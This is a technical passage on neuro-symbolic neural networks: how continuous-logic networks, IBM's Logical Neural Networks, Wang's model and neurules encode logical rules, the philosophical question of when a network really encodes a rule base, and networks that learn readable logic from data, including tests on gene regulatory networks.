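Here w₀ is a link's initial weight, w is its current weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A change of 1 adds a penalty of λ/2, and the penalty on a single link never exceeds λ, so a few large changes are penalized less than many moderate ones. That suits a reader, who would rather find three rules rewritten than thirty slightly changed. The 1994 experiments did not use the penalty.

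### Freezing the logic

A designer can also prevent blurring by keeping the logical neurons fixed during training. *Interpretable neural networks based on continuous-valued logic and multicriteria decision operators* (Csiszár, Csiszár and Dombi, 2019) does this with truth values that range from 0 to 1. The neurons apply a cutting function, [t], which returns 0 if t is below 0, 1 if t is above 1, and t otherwise.

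| Operation | Formula | Value if x = 0.6 and y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| x AND y | [x + y − 1] | 0.3 |
| x OR y | [x + y] | 1 |
| NOT x | [1 − x] | 0.4 |
| if x then y | [y − x + 1] | 1 |

When every input is 0 or 1, these formulas give the same results as the ordinary truth tables. For values in between, "x or not x" is still always 1 and "x and not x" is still always 0. But "x and x" no longer equals x. For example, if x is 0.6, "x and x" is [0.6 + 0.6 − 1], which is 0.2. Entering the same condition twice therefore changes what a rule requires.

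In this design, only the first layer learns. Each of its neurons gives the truth value of an inequality such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > b, which is true when the point (x₁, x₂) lies on one side of a line. The later layers combine these inequalities with fixed weights and biases. To recognise points inside a triangle, for example, the designer connects three first-layer neurons to one AND neuron, and training only has to find the three lines. Csiszár and colleagues replace the cutting function with a smooth approximation during training, because backpropagation needs a function without corners.

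A reader can follow the logic, but the network learns the propositions in training. In a medical version, a reader could see that the diagnosis requires three conditions jointly, but one of them might be "0.7 times the temperature plus 0.2 times the pulse is above 40". Csiszár and colleagues demonstrate the design only on small two-dimensional examples and leave larger uses to future work. They note that a network could learn which connective to use by adjusting the bias, since only the bias distinguishes AND from OR, as with threshold neurons. Learning the bias would blur the connectives again, because a bias of −0.5, halfway between OR and AND, gives a third operation in which a high input can compensate for a low one.

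### IBM's LNN

*Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) describes IBM's LNN, which has one neuron for each proposition, no matter how many formulas it appears in, and one for each connective in each formula. For the two rules hair → mammal and (mammal AND predator) → beast, it has four proposition neurons, one AND neuron and two "if-then" neurons.

An "if-then" neuron holds the truth value of the rule itself, whereas a link in Wang's model only shows whether the rule's condition is true. The network can therefore represent a rule that is false or in doubt, and a user can ask whether a rule follows from the others.

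Every neuron has a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. With ordinary true-or-false inputs, there are four possible states:

| Lower bound | Upper bound | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unknown |
| 1 | 1 | true |
| 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | contradiction |

For values in between, the designer chooses a threshold α above ½. Values above α count as true, and values below 1 − α count as false. The fourth state lets the network record conflicting reports, which a neuron in Wang's model cannot do.

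Inference alternates between two passes. In the upward pass, each connective neuron computes its bounds from those of its parts. In the downward pass, the network uses what it knows about a whole formula to tighten the bounds of the parts. With all weights at 1, the connectives follow the same formulas as those of Csiszár and colleagues, and a rule "if x then y" tightens its parts like this (L is a lower bound, U an upper bound and R the rule):

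- L(y) is at least L(x) + L(R) − 1, which is modus ponens.
- U(x) is at most U(y) + 1 − L(R), which is modus tollens.

Suppose both animal rules are true and someone reports that an animal has hair but is not a beast:

| Step | Formula used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hair → mammal, forwards | the lower bound of "mammal" rises to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | (mammal AND predator) → beast, backwards | the upper bound of the AND neuron falls to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
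| 3 | mammal AND predator, downwards | the upper bound of "predator" falls to 0 |

The network infers that the animal is not a predator. Wang's model would leave "predator" at 0. If the report of hair were uncertain, with a lower bound of 0.8, "mammal" would have a lower bound of 0.8 and "predator" an upper bound of 0.2.

Bounds can only tighten, so the process can't oscillate. Riegel and colleagues prove that in the propositional case it comes as close as desired to its final values in a finite number of steps. Because bounds can't loosen, the process is also unsuitable for "unless" rules. If the network has inferred that a mollusc has a shell, adding the fact that it is an octopus can produce a contradiction but can't withdraw the conclusion.

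### What the completeness proof covers

A reasoning method is sound if everything it derives follows from the premises, and complete if it can derive everything that follows from them. In *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics*, Fagin, Riegel and Gray (2020) prove both properties for a large class of logics with truth values between 0 and 1, including weighted versions. They conclude that inference in IBM's LNN is provably sound and complete.

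The proof, however, covers a formal system with one axiom and six inference rules, not the upward and downward passes. The system's statements can restrict the values of several formulas jointly, and Fagin and colleagues show why this matters. If "A or B" has the value 0.5 under the formulas above, the values of A and B must add up to 0.5. The neurons for A and B in IBM's LNN have separate bounds, which can express only that each value is at most 0.5 and would also allow both to be 0.3.

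For example, one of the kidney-test rules requires the test for patients with diabetes, and the other requires it for patients without diabetes. If nobody knows whether the patient has diabetes, "diabetic" has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. The first rule can raise the lower bound of "needs a kidney test" only to that of "diabetic", which is 0, and the second only to that of "not diabetic", which is also 0. Like Wang's model, IBM's LNN therefore fails to conclude that the patient needs a kidney test.

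A user could still get the answer by entering "does not need a kidney test" as a fact. The first rule would then make "diabetic" false, the second would make it true, and the contradiction would show that the patient needs the test. But this method misses some contradictions. For example, no truth assignment satisfies all four formulas "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B", but if A and B both start as unknown, none of the formulas tightens a bound, so the network doesn't detect the contradiction.

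Riegel and colleagues prove that, in a version of the network where the bounds apply to probabilities, the passes compute bounds that always contain the full range of possible values but may be too wide. Fagin and colleagues also give a procedure that always decides whether one statement follows from others in two common logics. It splits the problem into systems of linear inequalities, and the number of systems can grow exponentially. They show that the problem is at least as hard as entailment in propositional logic.

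In practice, the passes are often enough. On a standard test with 102,707 facts about a fictional university, IBM's LNN found every correct answer to 14 queries and gave no wrong ones. It also proved all 25 theorems that Riegel and colleagues tried, which they had selected from 937 common-sense reasoning problems by leaving out those with features the network did not support.

### Training that keeps OR an OR

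Riegel and colleagues point out that KBANN's neurons don't necessarily still act as logical gates after training. IBM's LNN can also learn weights, but with constraints to prevent this. An OR neuron computes

f(1 − β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where β controls the bias, the weights measure the importance of the inputs, and f can be the cutting function. Training may change β and the weights only as long as the neuron is true whenever one input is true, even if all the others are 0, and false whenever all its inputs are false. Take two inputs and α = 0.75. With β = 1.75 and both weights at 2, one input at 0.75 and the other at 0 give −0.75 + 1.5 = 0.75, which just reaches the threshold for true. Two inputs at 0.25 give −0.75 + 1 = 0.25, which is just low enough for false.

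These constraints don't let any weight fall to zero, so training can't discard an irrelevant condition. Riegel and colleagues therefore offer a specially shaped function f that lets weights reach zero. But if the weight of B falls to zero, a neuron labelled "A or B" responds only to A, so the reader still has to check the weights.

Training can also change how strongly the network holds a rule, because training penalises contradictions, meaning neurons whose lower bound exceeds their upper bound. In one test, Riegel and colleagues entered facts about eight people and some general rules, including one that smokers have cancer. The facts contradicted some of the rules, and training removed the conflicts partly by weakening those rules. The lower bound on the cancer rule, for example, ended at 0.57, so the rule is still readable but no longer means that every smoker has cancer. The course slides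 in Arizona State University's *Logical Neural Networks* raise the question of whether weights on the connectives change the meaning of the knowledge that people put in. They also note that the network can't learn the structure of new rules.

### One wiring, three rule bases

Wang objects to neurons that can stand for a fact, a connective or both. The 2021 paper compares three rule bases:

- S1: (a AND b) OR (b AND not c) → d; e OR (b AND not c) → f
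- S2: a AND b → h; h OR (b AND not c) → d; e OR (b AND not c) → f
- S3: b AND not c → i; (a AND b) OR i → d; e OR i → f

The rule bases S1, S2 and S3 all give the same network of eight neurons in the style of Csiszár and colleagues. One neuron computes "a AND b", and only in S2 does it also stand for the fact h. Another computes "b AND not c", and in S3 it also stands for i. A person who sees only the wiring cannot tell which rule base the builder started from, whereas Wang's model produces a different network for each.

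Labels remove most of this problem. If every neuron that stands for a fact has a name and the others don't, a reader can see whether h or i is in the network. This is hard to object to, since Wang's networks are also unreadable without labels.

In S2, the neuron for h outputs 0 whenever "a AND b" is false. This amounts to the closed-world assumption for h, and even with labels, a reader can't tell whether the builder intended it. In IBM's LNN, h, the AND and the "if-then" each have their own neuron, so the three rule bases produce different networks and h can be true while "a AND b" is false.

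In the 2019 paper, Wang gives a more practical reason for keeping facts and connectives apart. Suppose someone removes a and everything that depends on it from the rule base. In S1, they can also remove the neuron for "a AND b". In S2, they have to keep it because h is still a condition for d. A program that edits such a network therefore needs a way to identify each neuron's role. A label on each neuron would provide this, but the program would still need a separate procedure for each role.

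### Several rules in one neuron

Wang's other target is the neurule, a single weighted neuron that can hold several rules with the same conclusion. Each condition counts as 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and the neuron fires if the weighted sum plus the bias is at least zero. One neurule, R7, holds the four rules about malignant bone disease that Wang's model stores as four composite links:

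1. No reaction to anti-inflammatories, aged 21–35, continuous pain, no fever
2. No reaction to anti-inflammatories, aged 21–35, night pain
3. No reaction to anti-inflammatories, aged 0–20, continuous pain, no fever
4. No reaction to anti-inflammatories, aged 0–20, night pain, no fever

R7 has a bias of −9.7 and six weights: 12.4 for no reaction, 12.3 for night pain, 11.9 for ages 21–35, 8.8 for continuous pain, 8.4 for ages 0–20 and 4.5 for no fever. A patient who fits rule 1 scores

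−9.7 + 12.4 − 12.3 + 11.9 + 8.8 − 8.4 + 4.5 = 7.2.

Few people could read the four rules from these seven numbers. Changing one rule is even harder. Suppose doctors find that rule 1 is wrong. Wang considers lowering the score by changing the bias to −17, or by raising the weight for night pain to 19.6:

| Patient | Original score | Bias −17 | Night pain 19.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fits rule 1 | 7.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
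| fits rule 2, no fever | 14.2 | 6.9 | 21.5 |
| fits rule 2, fever | 5.2 | **−2.1** | 12.5 |
| fits rule 3 | 0.2 | **−7.1** | **−7.1** |
| fits rule 4 | 7.2 | **−0.1** | 14.5 |

The scores in bold are mistakes. As Wang points out, changing the bias deletes rules 3 and 4 along with rule 1. It also makes rule 2 fail for patients with a fever. Changing the weight for night pain deletes rule 3.

Wang concludes that adjusting a neurule is "uneasy", but in this case, where rule 1 is removed, it is impossible. Among patients with continuous pain, no fever and no reaction to anti-inflammatories, those aged 21–35 must now score below zero, while rule 3 requires those aged 0–20 to score at least zero. Being in the younger group must therefore raise the score. Among patients with night pain, a fever and no reaction, rule 2 covers those aged 21–35 but no rule covers those aged 0–20, so being in the younger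 group must lower the score. Age contributes the same amount whatever the symptoms, so no choice of weights and bias can satisfy both requirements. The builder would have to divide the remaining rules between two neurules, whereas in Wang's model the builder only has to remove one composite link.

In return, the neurule is much smaller. It has six links and a bias, while the four composite links have 15 parts.

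### Counting all the parts

Wang also claims that the model uses fewer neurons, for example three for XOR, compared with seven in the design of Csiszár and colleagues. Their example actually computes the negation of XOR, because its output is positive when two numbers have the same sign. The seven neurons also seem to include two that only turn the numbers into truth values. If the inputs are already true or false, their formulas can compute XOR with five neurons: the two inputs, [a − b], [b − a] and an OR.

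A threshold network needs only four neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR) if the inputs also have direct links to the output. The hidden neuron computes A AND B, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5. The output neuron has a bias of −0.5 and receives links of weight 1 from A and B and a link of weight −2 from the hidden neuron. It fires if exactly one input is true. If both are true, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so it does not fire.

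Wang's network saves this last neuron by making its links do more. A link from A that B can block does the work of an AND neuron for "A and not B". A fairer comparison counts every part:

| Network for XOR | Neurons | Links | Joins or biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's model, inhibitory links | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Wang's model, composite links | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| threshold neurons, direct links | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
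| continuous-logic neurons | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| IBM's LNN | 9 | 10 | 4 | 23 |

The row for IBM's LNN assumes the formula "(A and not B) or (not A and B) → C". Wang's networks are still the smallest, though the parts are not equally simple. IBM's LNN is the largest partly because it also contains the parts needed to reason backwards.

The order can change when several rules share a combination of conditions. Suppose the same ten symptoms, when all present, lead to ten different conclusions. Wang's model needs a composite link with ten parts for each conclusion, or 100 parts in total. A network with an AND neuron needs ten links into that neuron and ten out of it. Wang's model can match this only if the builder adds a neuron for the combination, as S3 does with i. If doctors have a name for the combination, as they often do, the neuron would stand for a fact, such as the presence of a particular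 syndrome. Without a name, the same neuron with the same links would be the kind of AND neuron Wang wants to avoid.

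## When a structure really encodes a rule

A neuron for a syndrome and a neuron for AND can have identical links, so something besides the wiring has to determine which reading of a network is correct. Odense and d'Avila Garcez define what it takes for a network to encode a rule base. Their definition has three ingredients:

- An encoding map pairs each state of the network with a set of truth assignments. It has to be a set because a state may leave some atoms open.
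- The settled states are the ones the network keeps returning to, however long it runs. They can be fixed points or parts of a repeating cycle. In a network that only passes activity forwards, they are the pairs of inputs and resulting outputs.
- A method of combination merges the sets for all the settled states into one. It is usually the union (assignments that appear in any of the sets) or the intersection (assignments that appear in all of them).

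The network is a neural model of a rule base if the combined set contains at least one truth assignment and every assignment in it satisfies the rules. Without the first condition, a network with an empty combined set would count as a neural model of every rule base, because the set would contain no assignment that breaks a rule. The network is a semantic encoding if, in addition, every formula that is true under all the assignments in the combined set follows from the rule base. With a finite number of atoms, this means that the combined set is exactly the set of models of the rule base.

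### Satisfying the rules and capturing them

The two networks for the elephant and giraffe rules show the difference. Their five atoms allow 32 truth assignments, of which 25 satisfy both rules. Suppose that someone always reports whether each of the three conditions is true, and that a conclusion at 0 may be either true or false. The union for the network with composite links then contains all 25 of those assignments, so that network is a semantic encoding. The union for the network with single links and inhibition contains only 15 of them because, as the eight-case test showed, it draws conclusions that the rules don't entail. None of its settled states breaks a rule, so it is still a neural model, and a tester who looked only for broken rules would find nothing wrong with it. But it excludes a short-nosed, short-necked animal that is neither an elephant nor a giraffe, which the rules allow.

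Whether a network encodes a rule base also depends on the logic used. The small threshold network for A → C, B → C and the fact A settles on only one of the rule base's two models, so under ordinary propositional logic it is only a neural model. In logic programming, a model has to be a fixed point of the operator T_P, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that this rule base has only one such model. The network is therefore a semantic encoding of the rule base read as a logic program.

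In Wang's model, a great deal depends on how the reader interprets 0. Take the network for hair → mammal, and suppose someone reports only whether the animal has hair:

| Report | Hair | Mammal | Truth assignments if 0 means unknown | Truth assignments if 0 means false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hair | 1 | 1 | both true | both true |
| no hair | −1 | 0 | hair false, mammal true or false | both false |

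The same wiring encodes different rules depending on what 0 means. If 0 means unknown, the union consists of the three truth assignments that satisfy "if it has hair, it is a mammal". If 0 means false, it consists of the two that satisfy "it has hair if and only if it is a mammal".

The definition fits Wang's model less well when the input is incomplete. If nobody reports anything, both neurons stay at 0, and that state is compatible with all four truth assignments, including the one that breaks the rule. If the union included that state, the network would encode no rule. Taking the intersection instead doesn't help, because the two states in the table have no truth assignment in common. We therefore have to count only states with complete inputs, which is awkward for a model whose third state exists to represent incomplete inputs.

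### A network that never comes to rest

Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate their definition with a network for "A and B have the same truth value". It has two threshold neurons, A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a link of weight −1 to itself, and a link of weight −1.5 to the other. If a and b are the current states, the total at A is 2 − a − 1.5b and the total at B is 2 − b − 1.5a.

| Current A, B | Total at A | Total at B | Next A, B |
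|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0, 0 |

From any starting state, the network eventually alternates between 1, 1 and 0, 0. With 1 as true and 0 as false, the union contains the rule's two models, one with both atoms true and one with both false, so the network is a semantic encoding of the rule. The intersection would be empty. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare the alternation to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see flip between two equally good interpretations.

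A person looking at the diagram could easily conclude from the negative links between A and B that A and B exclude each other, which is nearly the opposite of what the network encodes.

The result also depends on timing. The table assumes both neurons update at once. If they take turns, as in a Hopfield network, updating A in state (1, 1) gives (0, 1), and B then stays at 1. The network keeps visiting (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but never returns to (0, 0). Those three states are the models of "A or B", so the same links, weights and encoding map now encode a different rule.

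### The triviality argument

So far, each encoding map has translated neuron states in an obvious way. The definition itself doesn't require this, and without some restriction on the map it becomes worthless. The argument goes as follows:

1. A network encodes a rule base if some encoding map makes the combined set equal to the set of the rule base's models.
2. An encoding map may pair any state with any set of truth assignments.
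3. Every network under consideration has at least one settled state.
4. For any consistent rule base, there is therefore a map that pairs every settled state with the full set of its models. Union and intersection both return that same set.
5. Every such network therefore encodes every consistent rule base.

If a single neuron is always at 1, one map can pair this state with the ten models of the two animal rules, and another can pair it with the models of the four rules about bone disease. By the definition, the neuron then encodes both rule bases, even though all the information about animals and bones is in the maps.

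Philosophers know this problem from the debate about whether the mind is a computer. Hilary Putnam argued that if we may match physical states to abstract ones however we like, we can treat any physical system as an implementation of any automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules. John Searle made the same point by saying that, on this view, the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word-processing program. D'Avila Garcez and Odense call the neural network version the Wordstar problem.

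### One gate, two connectives

Even a small and natural change to the map can change what a device computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate whose voltages are either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts):

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
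| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The fourth column is the truth table for AND, and the last is the truth table for OR. Nothing in the gate determines which reading is correct. Likewise, the threshold neuron with a bias of −1.5 is an AND neuron only if we take 1 to mean true.

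Swapping true and false also turns XOR into "both inputs have the same value". The swap doesn't change NOT or "at least two of A, C and F", the rule that Towell and Shavlik had to work out from a neuron's weights. Nor does it change any circuit built only from parts that it leaves unchanged.

The swap reverses implications. A positive link from "hair" to "mammal" normally means that an animal with hair is a mammal. If 1 means false and −1 means true, it means that an animal without hair is not a mammal, or equivalently that every mammal has hair. The composite link for mammal, predator → beast would mean that every beast is a mammal or a predator (or both). A reader who confused the two states would still recover a tidy but incorrect list of rules.

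A different ambiguity arises when someone has to group several physical values into true and false. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that people usually confuse this ambiguity with the earlier one. The XOR network in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook has a hidden neuron that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the number of true inputs. The neuron computes AND if only 2 counts as true, and OR if 1 does as well. High values mean true in both cases, but the cut-off differs.

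Fresco and colleagues think a physical description such as the voltage table is a scientific hypothesis about the device, so nobody can choose it just to get a desired result. This rules out the claim about Searle's wall, but the gate is still both an AND gate and an OR gate.

### Restricting the map

The usual reply to the triviality argument rejects step 2. The most common restriction requires one neuron for each proposition and the same rule for translating every neuron's value into a truth value. The neuron that is always at 1 can then represent only one proposition, so it no longer encodes rules about animals or bones.

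A network of four neurons with the values 0 and 1 has 16 states. Without restrictions, each state could stand for any of the 2¹⁶ sets of truth assignments to four atoms, which gives 2²⁵⁶ possible maps from states to sets. If each neuron stands for one atom, there are 24 ways to match atoms to neurons and two sensible choices of which value means true, so only 48 maps remain.

Someone still has to say which of the 48 applies. The builder also has to say which neurons are visible, because the map ignores hidden ones. In the network that fits S1, S2 and S3, the rule base a reader recovers depends on whether h and i are visible.

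A semantic encoding also does not identify which rules the builder wrote down. Adding hair, predator → beast to the two animal rules does not change their models, because the new rule already follows from the other two. Any network that encodes the shorter list therefore also encodes the longer one. Wang's construction would give the longer list an extra composite link, but the reader needs a convention for links as well as a map for states to use this difference.

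Requiring one neuron per proposition is too strict for some purposes. A rule base that covers infinitely many individuals, for example, would need infinitely many neurons. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore also allow maps in which some neurons identify an individual and others give its properties. In their example, the four joint states of two neurons identify the individuals a, b, c and d, and two more neurons show whether that individual has the properties R₁ and R₂. Four neurons then cover eight propositions. Each settled state describes only one individual, so no single state shows all the facts, and the correct way to combine the states is by intersection.

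In the philosophy of mind, some replies require that the parts of a physical system relate to one another as the parts of the computation do. Others require that the system's states carry information about the outside world, or that the computation benefits the organism. Similarly, D'Avila Garcez and Odense consider a network's encoding interesting if it affects how well the network learns a dataset. They acknowledge that nobody has yet produced general conditions for this. A useful encoding might still be unreadable, so a doctor who wants to check the rules needs the one-neuron restriction more than a high score.

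### Undefined links

Researchers were drawing networks of labelled nodes and links to represent knowledge long before Wang. Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, complained that these researchers often hadn't decided what their links meant. Suppose a node has one link to TELEPHONE and another to BLACK. It could stand for the idea of a black telephone, or it could assert that all telephones are black, or only that some are.

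Woods also considers a link called HEIGHT from JOHN to "6 feet", which seems to point to a value. To store "John's height is greater than 6 feet", people would put a condition, "greater than 6 feet", at the end of the same link instead of a value. To store "John's height is greater than Sue's", they would need nodes for both heights and a link between them. If the network also has a link called HIT from JOHN to MARY, the program has to treat HIT and HEIGHT differently, although they look alike on paper. Woods insists that the designer can't leave this difference to the reader's intuition.

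Wang can reply that the model defines every type of link by what triggers it and what it does. This is a good reply, and close to Woods's own view that a procedure for deciding whether a statement is true can specify its meaning. But Wang doesn't always stick to one interpretation. An arrow can mean a strict rule, a sequence of events or, with a weight of 0.3, a frequency. Links into "mammal" from "hair" and "milk" could define a mammal or just list two signs of one.

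The definition of semantic encoding can settle some of these questions. For example, the network doesn't encode Wang's claim that pyrite and oxygen give no sulphur trioxide, because a conclusion left at 0 (unknown) is compatible with either truth value.

### Suggestive labels

A year after Woods, McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised the names that programmers gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what the program was supposed to demonstrate. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott suggests calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands. *Truly Part of You* describes the same test for a network with a link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND, which looks much less impressive once STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073.

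Applied to the two animal rules, the test leaves this:

- G1 → G2
- G2, G3 → G4

These could just as well be the rules that rain makes the ground wet and that wet ground and frost together give ice. The wiring determines how the propositions are connected, but not what they stand for.

This isn't a defect for logical inference, because renaming the neurons doesn't change the network's conclusions, just as an argument in logic stays valid whatever its letters stand for. McDermott's test only rules out the stronger claim that the network knows what a mammal is.

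Labels can also hide mistakes, such as the missing condition in Wang's tiger example. Someone who saw the "tiger" neuron without its label would describe it as "yellow with black stripes" and might notice that a condition is missing. Reading a network once with the names of the conclusions covered is therefore worthwhile.

### Labels with parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a deeper objection about labels that have logical structure. Suppose a neuron labeled "A and B" activates two others, labeled "A" and "B". Although this looks like the inference from a conjunction to its parts, the conjunction exists only in the label, and the network would work the same way if that neuron were called "C". In a written formula, A and B are literal parts of "A and B". *Connectionist Languages of Thought* describes this as the standard requirement for complex mental symbols, along with the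 condition that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts. One rule, "from X and Y, derive X", then covers every conjunction. In the network, someone has to wire up each conjunction separately and could miss some.

Wang's model largely avoids the problem for AND. If the neurons for A and B are both at 1, the state of the network represents "A and B", and the two neurons' states are parts of that state. A composite link also starts at the neurons for A and B, so no neuron needs a compound label.

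OR is harder. If someone knows that a patient has measles or rubella but not which, no combination of states for those two neurons can represent this. The builder could add a neuron for "measles or rubella", with a positive link from each disease, and two composite links:

- measles or rubella, not measles → rubella
- measles or rubella, not rubella → measles

These links partly justify the label, because the neuron now supports inferences that people draw from an OR. But nothing about the neuron guarantees those inferences, and the builder has to add similar links for every pair of diseases.

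IBM's Logical Neural Network (LNN) is a better example of a structure that encodes a rule. Every AND neuron has links to its parts and follows the same procedure. If an AND neuron is true, the downward pass makes all its parts true, whatever the neuron is labeled.

This answer doesn't extend to structure inside an atom. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", a property they called systematicity. A network with one neuron per proposition represents these sentences with two unrelated neurons, and a builder can include one without the other. The timing design of Shastri and Ajjanagadde does better because both sentences use the same nodes for John, Mary and the two roles.

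The dispute continues for trained networks. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued that a network trained by their method matches human systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that this network struggles to learn rules that differ even slightly from those in its training. Their result is about one model, and others may well do better. But even if a network handled every new combination correctly, a reader might not be able to locate the parts of a thought in it.

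### What "self-interpretable" can mean

No network can be interpretable "by self", as Wang puts it, if this means without an encoding map. One can defend the weaker claim that a single short convention, fixed in advance, lets a reader recover the form of the rules from any network wired to follow it.

Wang's convention fits on a page and stays the same whether the rules are about animals or bone disease. Anyone who wants to read a program such as WordStar into a wall has to write a new map for each program, and the map has to contain the program. The builder can also check that the rules come from the wiring by removing the link from "hair" to "mammal" and keeping the map. "Mammal" then stays at 0 whether or not the animal has hair, and the union contains all four truth assignments, so the rule is gone. With an arbitrary map, the wall would still implement WordStar after someone knocked a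 hole in it, because the map could be changed to fit.

The convention covers only the form of the rules, and the people who use the network decide what the terms mean. One of the four bone disease rules requires that the patient has no fever. Suppose one hospital records a fever from 37.5°C and another from 38.5°C. Their networks can still be identical. For a patient at 38°C who meets the rule's other conditions, the second hospital's network would diagnose the primary malignant type, but the first hospital's would not. If the hospitals merged their networks, nothing in the links would show that they had defined "fever" differently.

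## Networks that learn readable logic from data

Instead of agreeing on a definition of fever, the hospitals could let a network learn both the cut-off point and the rules from patient records. Backpropagation changes numbers in small steps, but a rule either contains a condition or doesn't. Designers therefore train a network in which a rule can partly include a condition, then round each value so that the condition is either included or left out. Without the rounding, the learned rules would be as hard to read as KBANN's after training.

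### Weights as degrees of belief

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns readable logic from data. It is unrelated to IBM's LNN despite the similar name. Each AND or OR neuron has a weight between −1 and 1 for every input. In an AND neuron, a weight of 0.8 for "ball" means there is a 0.8 probability that the rule requires a ball, and a weight of −0.65 for "green" means there is a 0.65 probability that the rule requires something that is not green.

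The inputs x₁ to xₙ are themselves probabilities between 0 and 1, and NOT x is 1 − x. The AND neuron computes

output = a × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ,

where fᵢ is 1 − wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) for a positive weight and 1 − |wᵢ|xᵢ for a negative one. The OR neuron computes

output = 1 − (1 − o) × g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ,

where gᵢ is 1 − wᵢxᵢ for a positive weight and 1 − |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ) for a negative one. A weight of 0 gives a factor of 1, so that input has no effect.

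Perreault and colleagues give the example of an AND neuron with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". With a = 1, it behaves like this:

| Object | Output before rounding | Output with weights 1, −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| heavy red ball | 1.00 | 1 |
| light red ball | 0.85 | 1 |
| light green ball | 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.30 | 0 |
| heavy red box | 0.20 | 0 |

After rounding, the neuron means "a ball that is not green", which nobody could say with confidence of the original weights.

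The numbers a and o allow for relevant facts missing from the data. If the records give an object's shape but not its colour, and 30% of balls are green, the best available rule for "green ball" has the single condition "ball" and a = 0.3. In turn, o is the probability that the conclusion is true when no rule for it applies. Setting o to 0 amounts to the closed-world assumption.

The formulas multiply probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose two rules are each right for 90% of the patients they cover. When both apply, the OR neuron outputs 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, although the correct figure is still 0.9 if the two rules cover the same patients. Perreault and colleagues accept that the independence assumption is usually false, but they keep it because an exact calculation would grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The formulas agree exactly with the truth tables if every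 input is 0 or 1, the weights are whole numbers, a is 1, and o is 0.

### Training and rounding

The network has one AND neuron for each rule and one OR neuron for each conclusion. Reversing the signs of an AND neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and replacing a with 1 − a, turns it into an OR neuron without changing what the network computes. The electronic gate that is both AND and OR has the same ambiguity. Perreault and colleagues remove the ambiguity by allowing negative weights only on links into the AND neurons, so a reader can interpret each AND neuron only as a rule.

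Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The program creates 128 candidate rules with random weights.
2. Backpropagation reduces the squared error plus two penalties. One discourages large weights, which favours short rules, and the other discourages neurons whose weights add up to less than 1, which would be nearly empty rules.
3. After each pass through the data, the program replaces rules that no longer affect the output with new random ones.
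4. When training ends, the program takes the weights one at a time, tries 0 and the nearest of 1 and −1, and keeps whichever gives the smaller error.
5. It briefly retrains the remaining continuous numbers and deletes every weight that the network can do without.
6. It sets a for each rule to the share of the records meeting the rule's conditions for which the conclusion is true.

The last step resembles Wang's link weights, which also count how often a conclusion followed. But here the number applies to the whole rule and affects the output.

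Replacing dead rules helps because the product in an AND neuron makes learning difficult. If ten conditions are unmet and each has a weight of 0.5, the output is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Lowering one of the weights to 0.4 raises the output by only 0.0002, so the gradients used in backpropagation are tiny. Rounding one weight at a time gives F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) about one percentage point higher on average than rounding all weights at 0.5, but it is slow because the program must recalculate the error for every weight.

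### Recovering the rules of gene networks

The clearest way to test whether a network learns the right rules is to train it on data generated by known rules. Biologists model some groups of genes as Boolean networks, in which each gene is either on or off and rules determine which genes are on at the next step. For example, gene 3 might turn on if gene 4 is off, or if gene 1 is on and gene 2 is off. Perreault and colleagues used four published models of this kind and trained on part of the full list of transitions from one step to the next.

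| Model | Genes | Rules | Accuracy with 8% of transitions | With 16% | With 40% | Best other method with 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammalian cell cycle | 10 | 23 | 92.4% | 98.5% | 100% | 94.4% |
| fission yeast | 10 | 24 | 91.6% | 97.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| budding yeast | 12 | 54 | 97.0% | 99.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| thale cress flowers | 15 | 28 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.8% |

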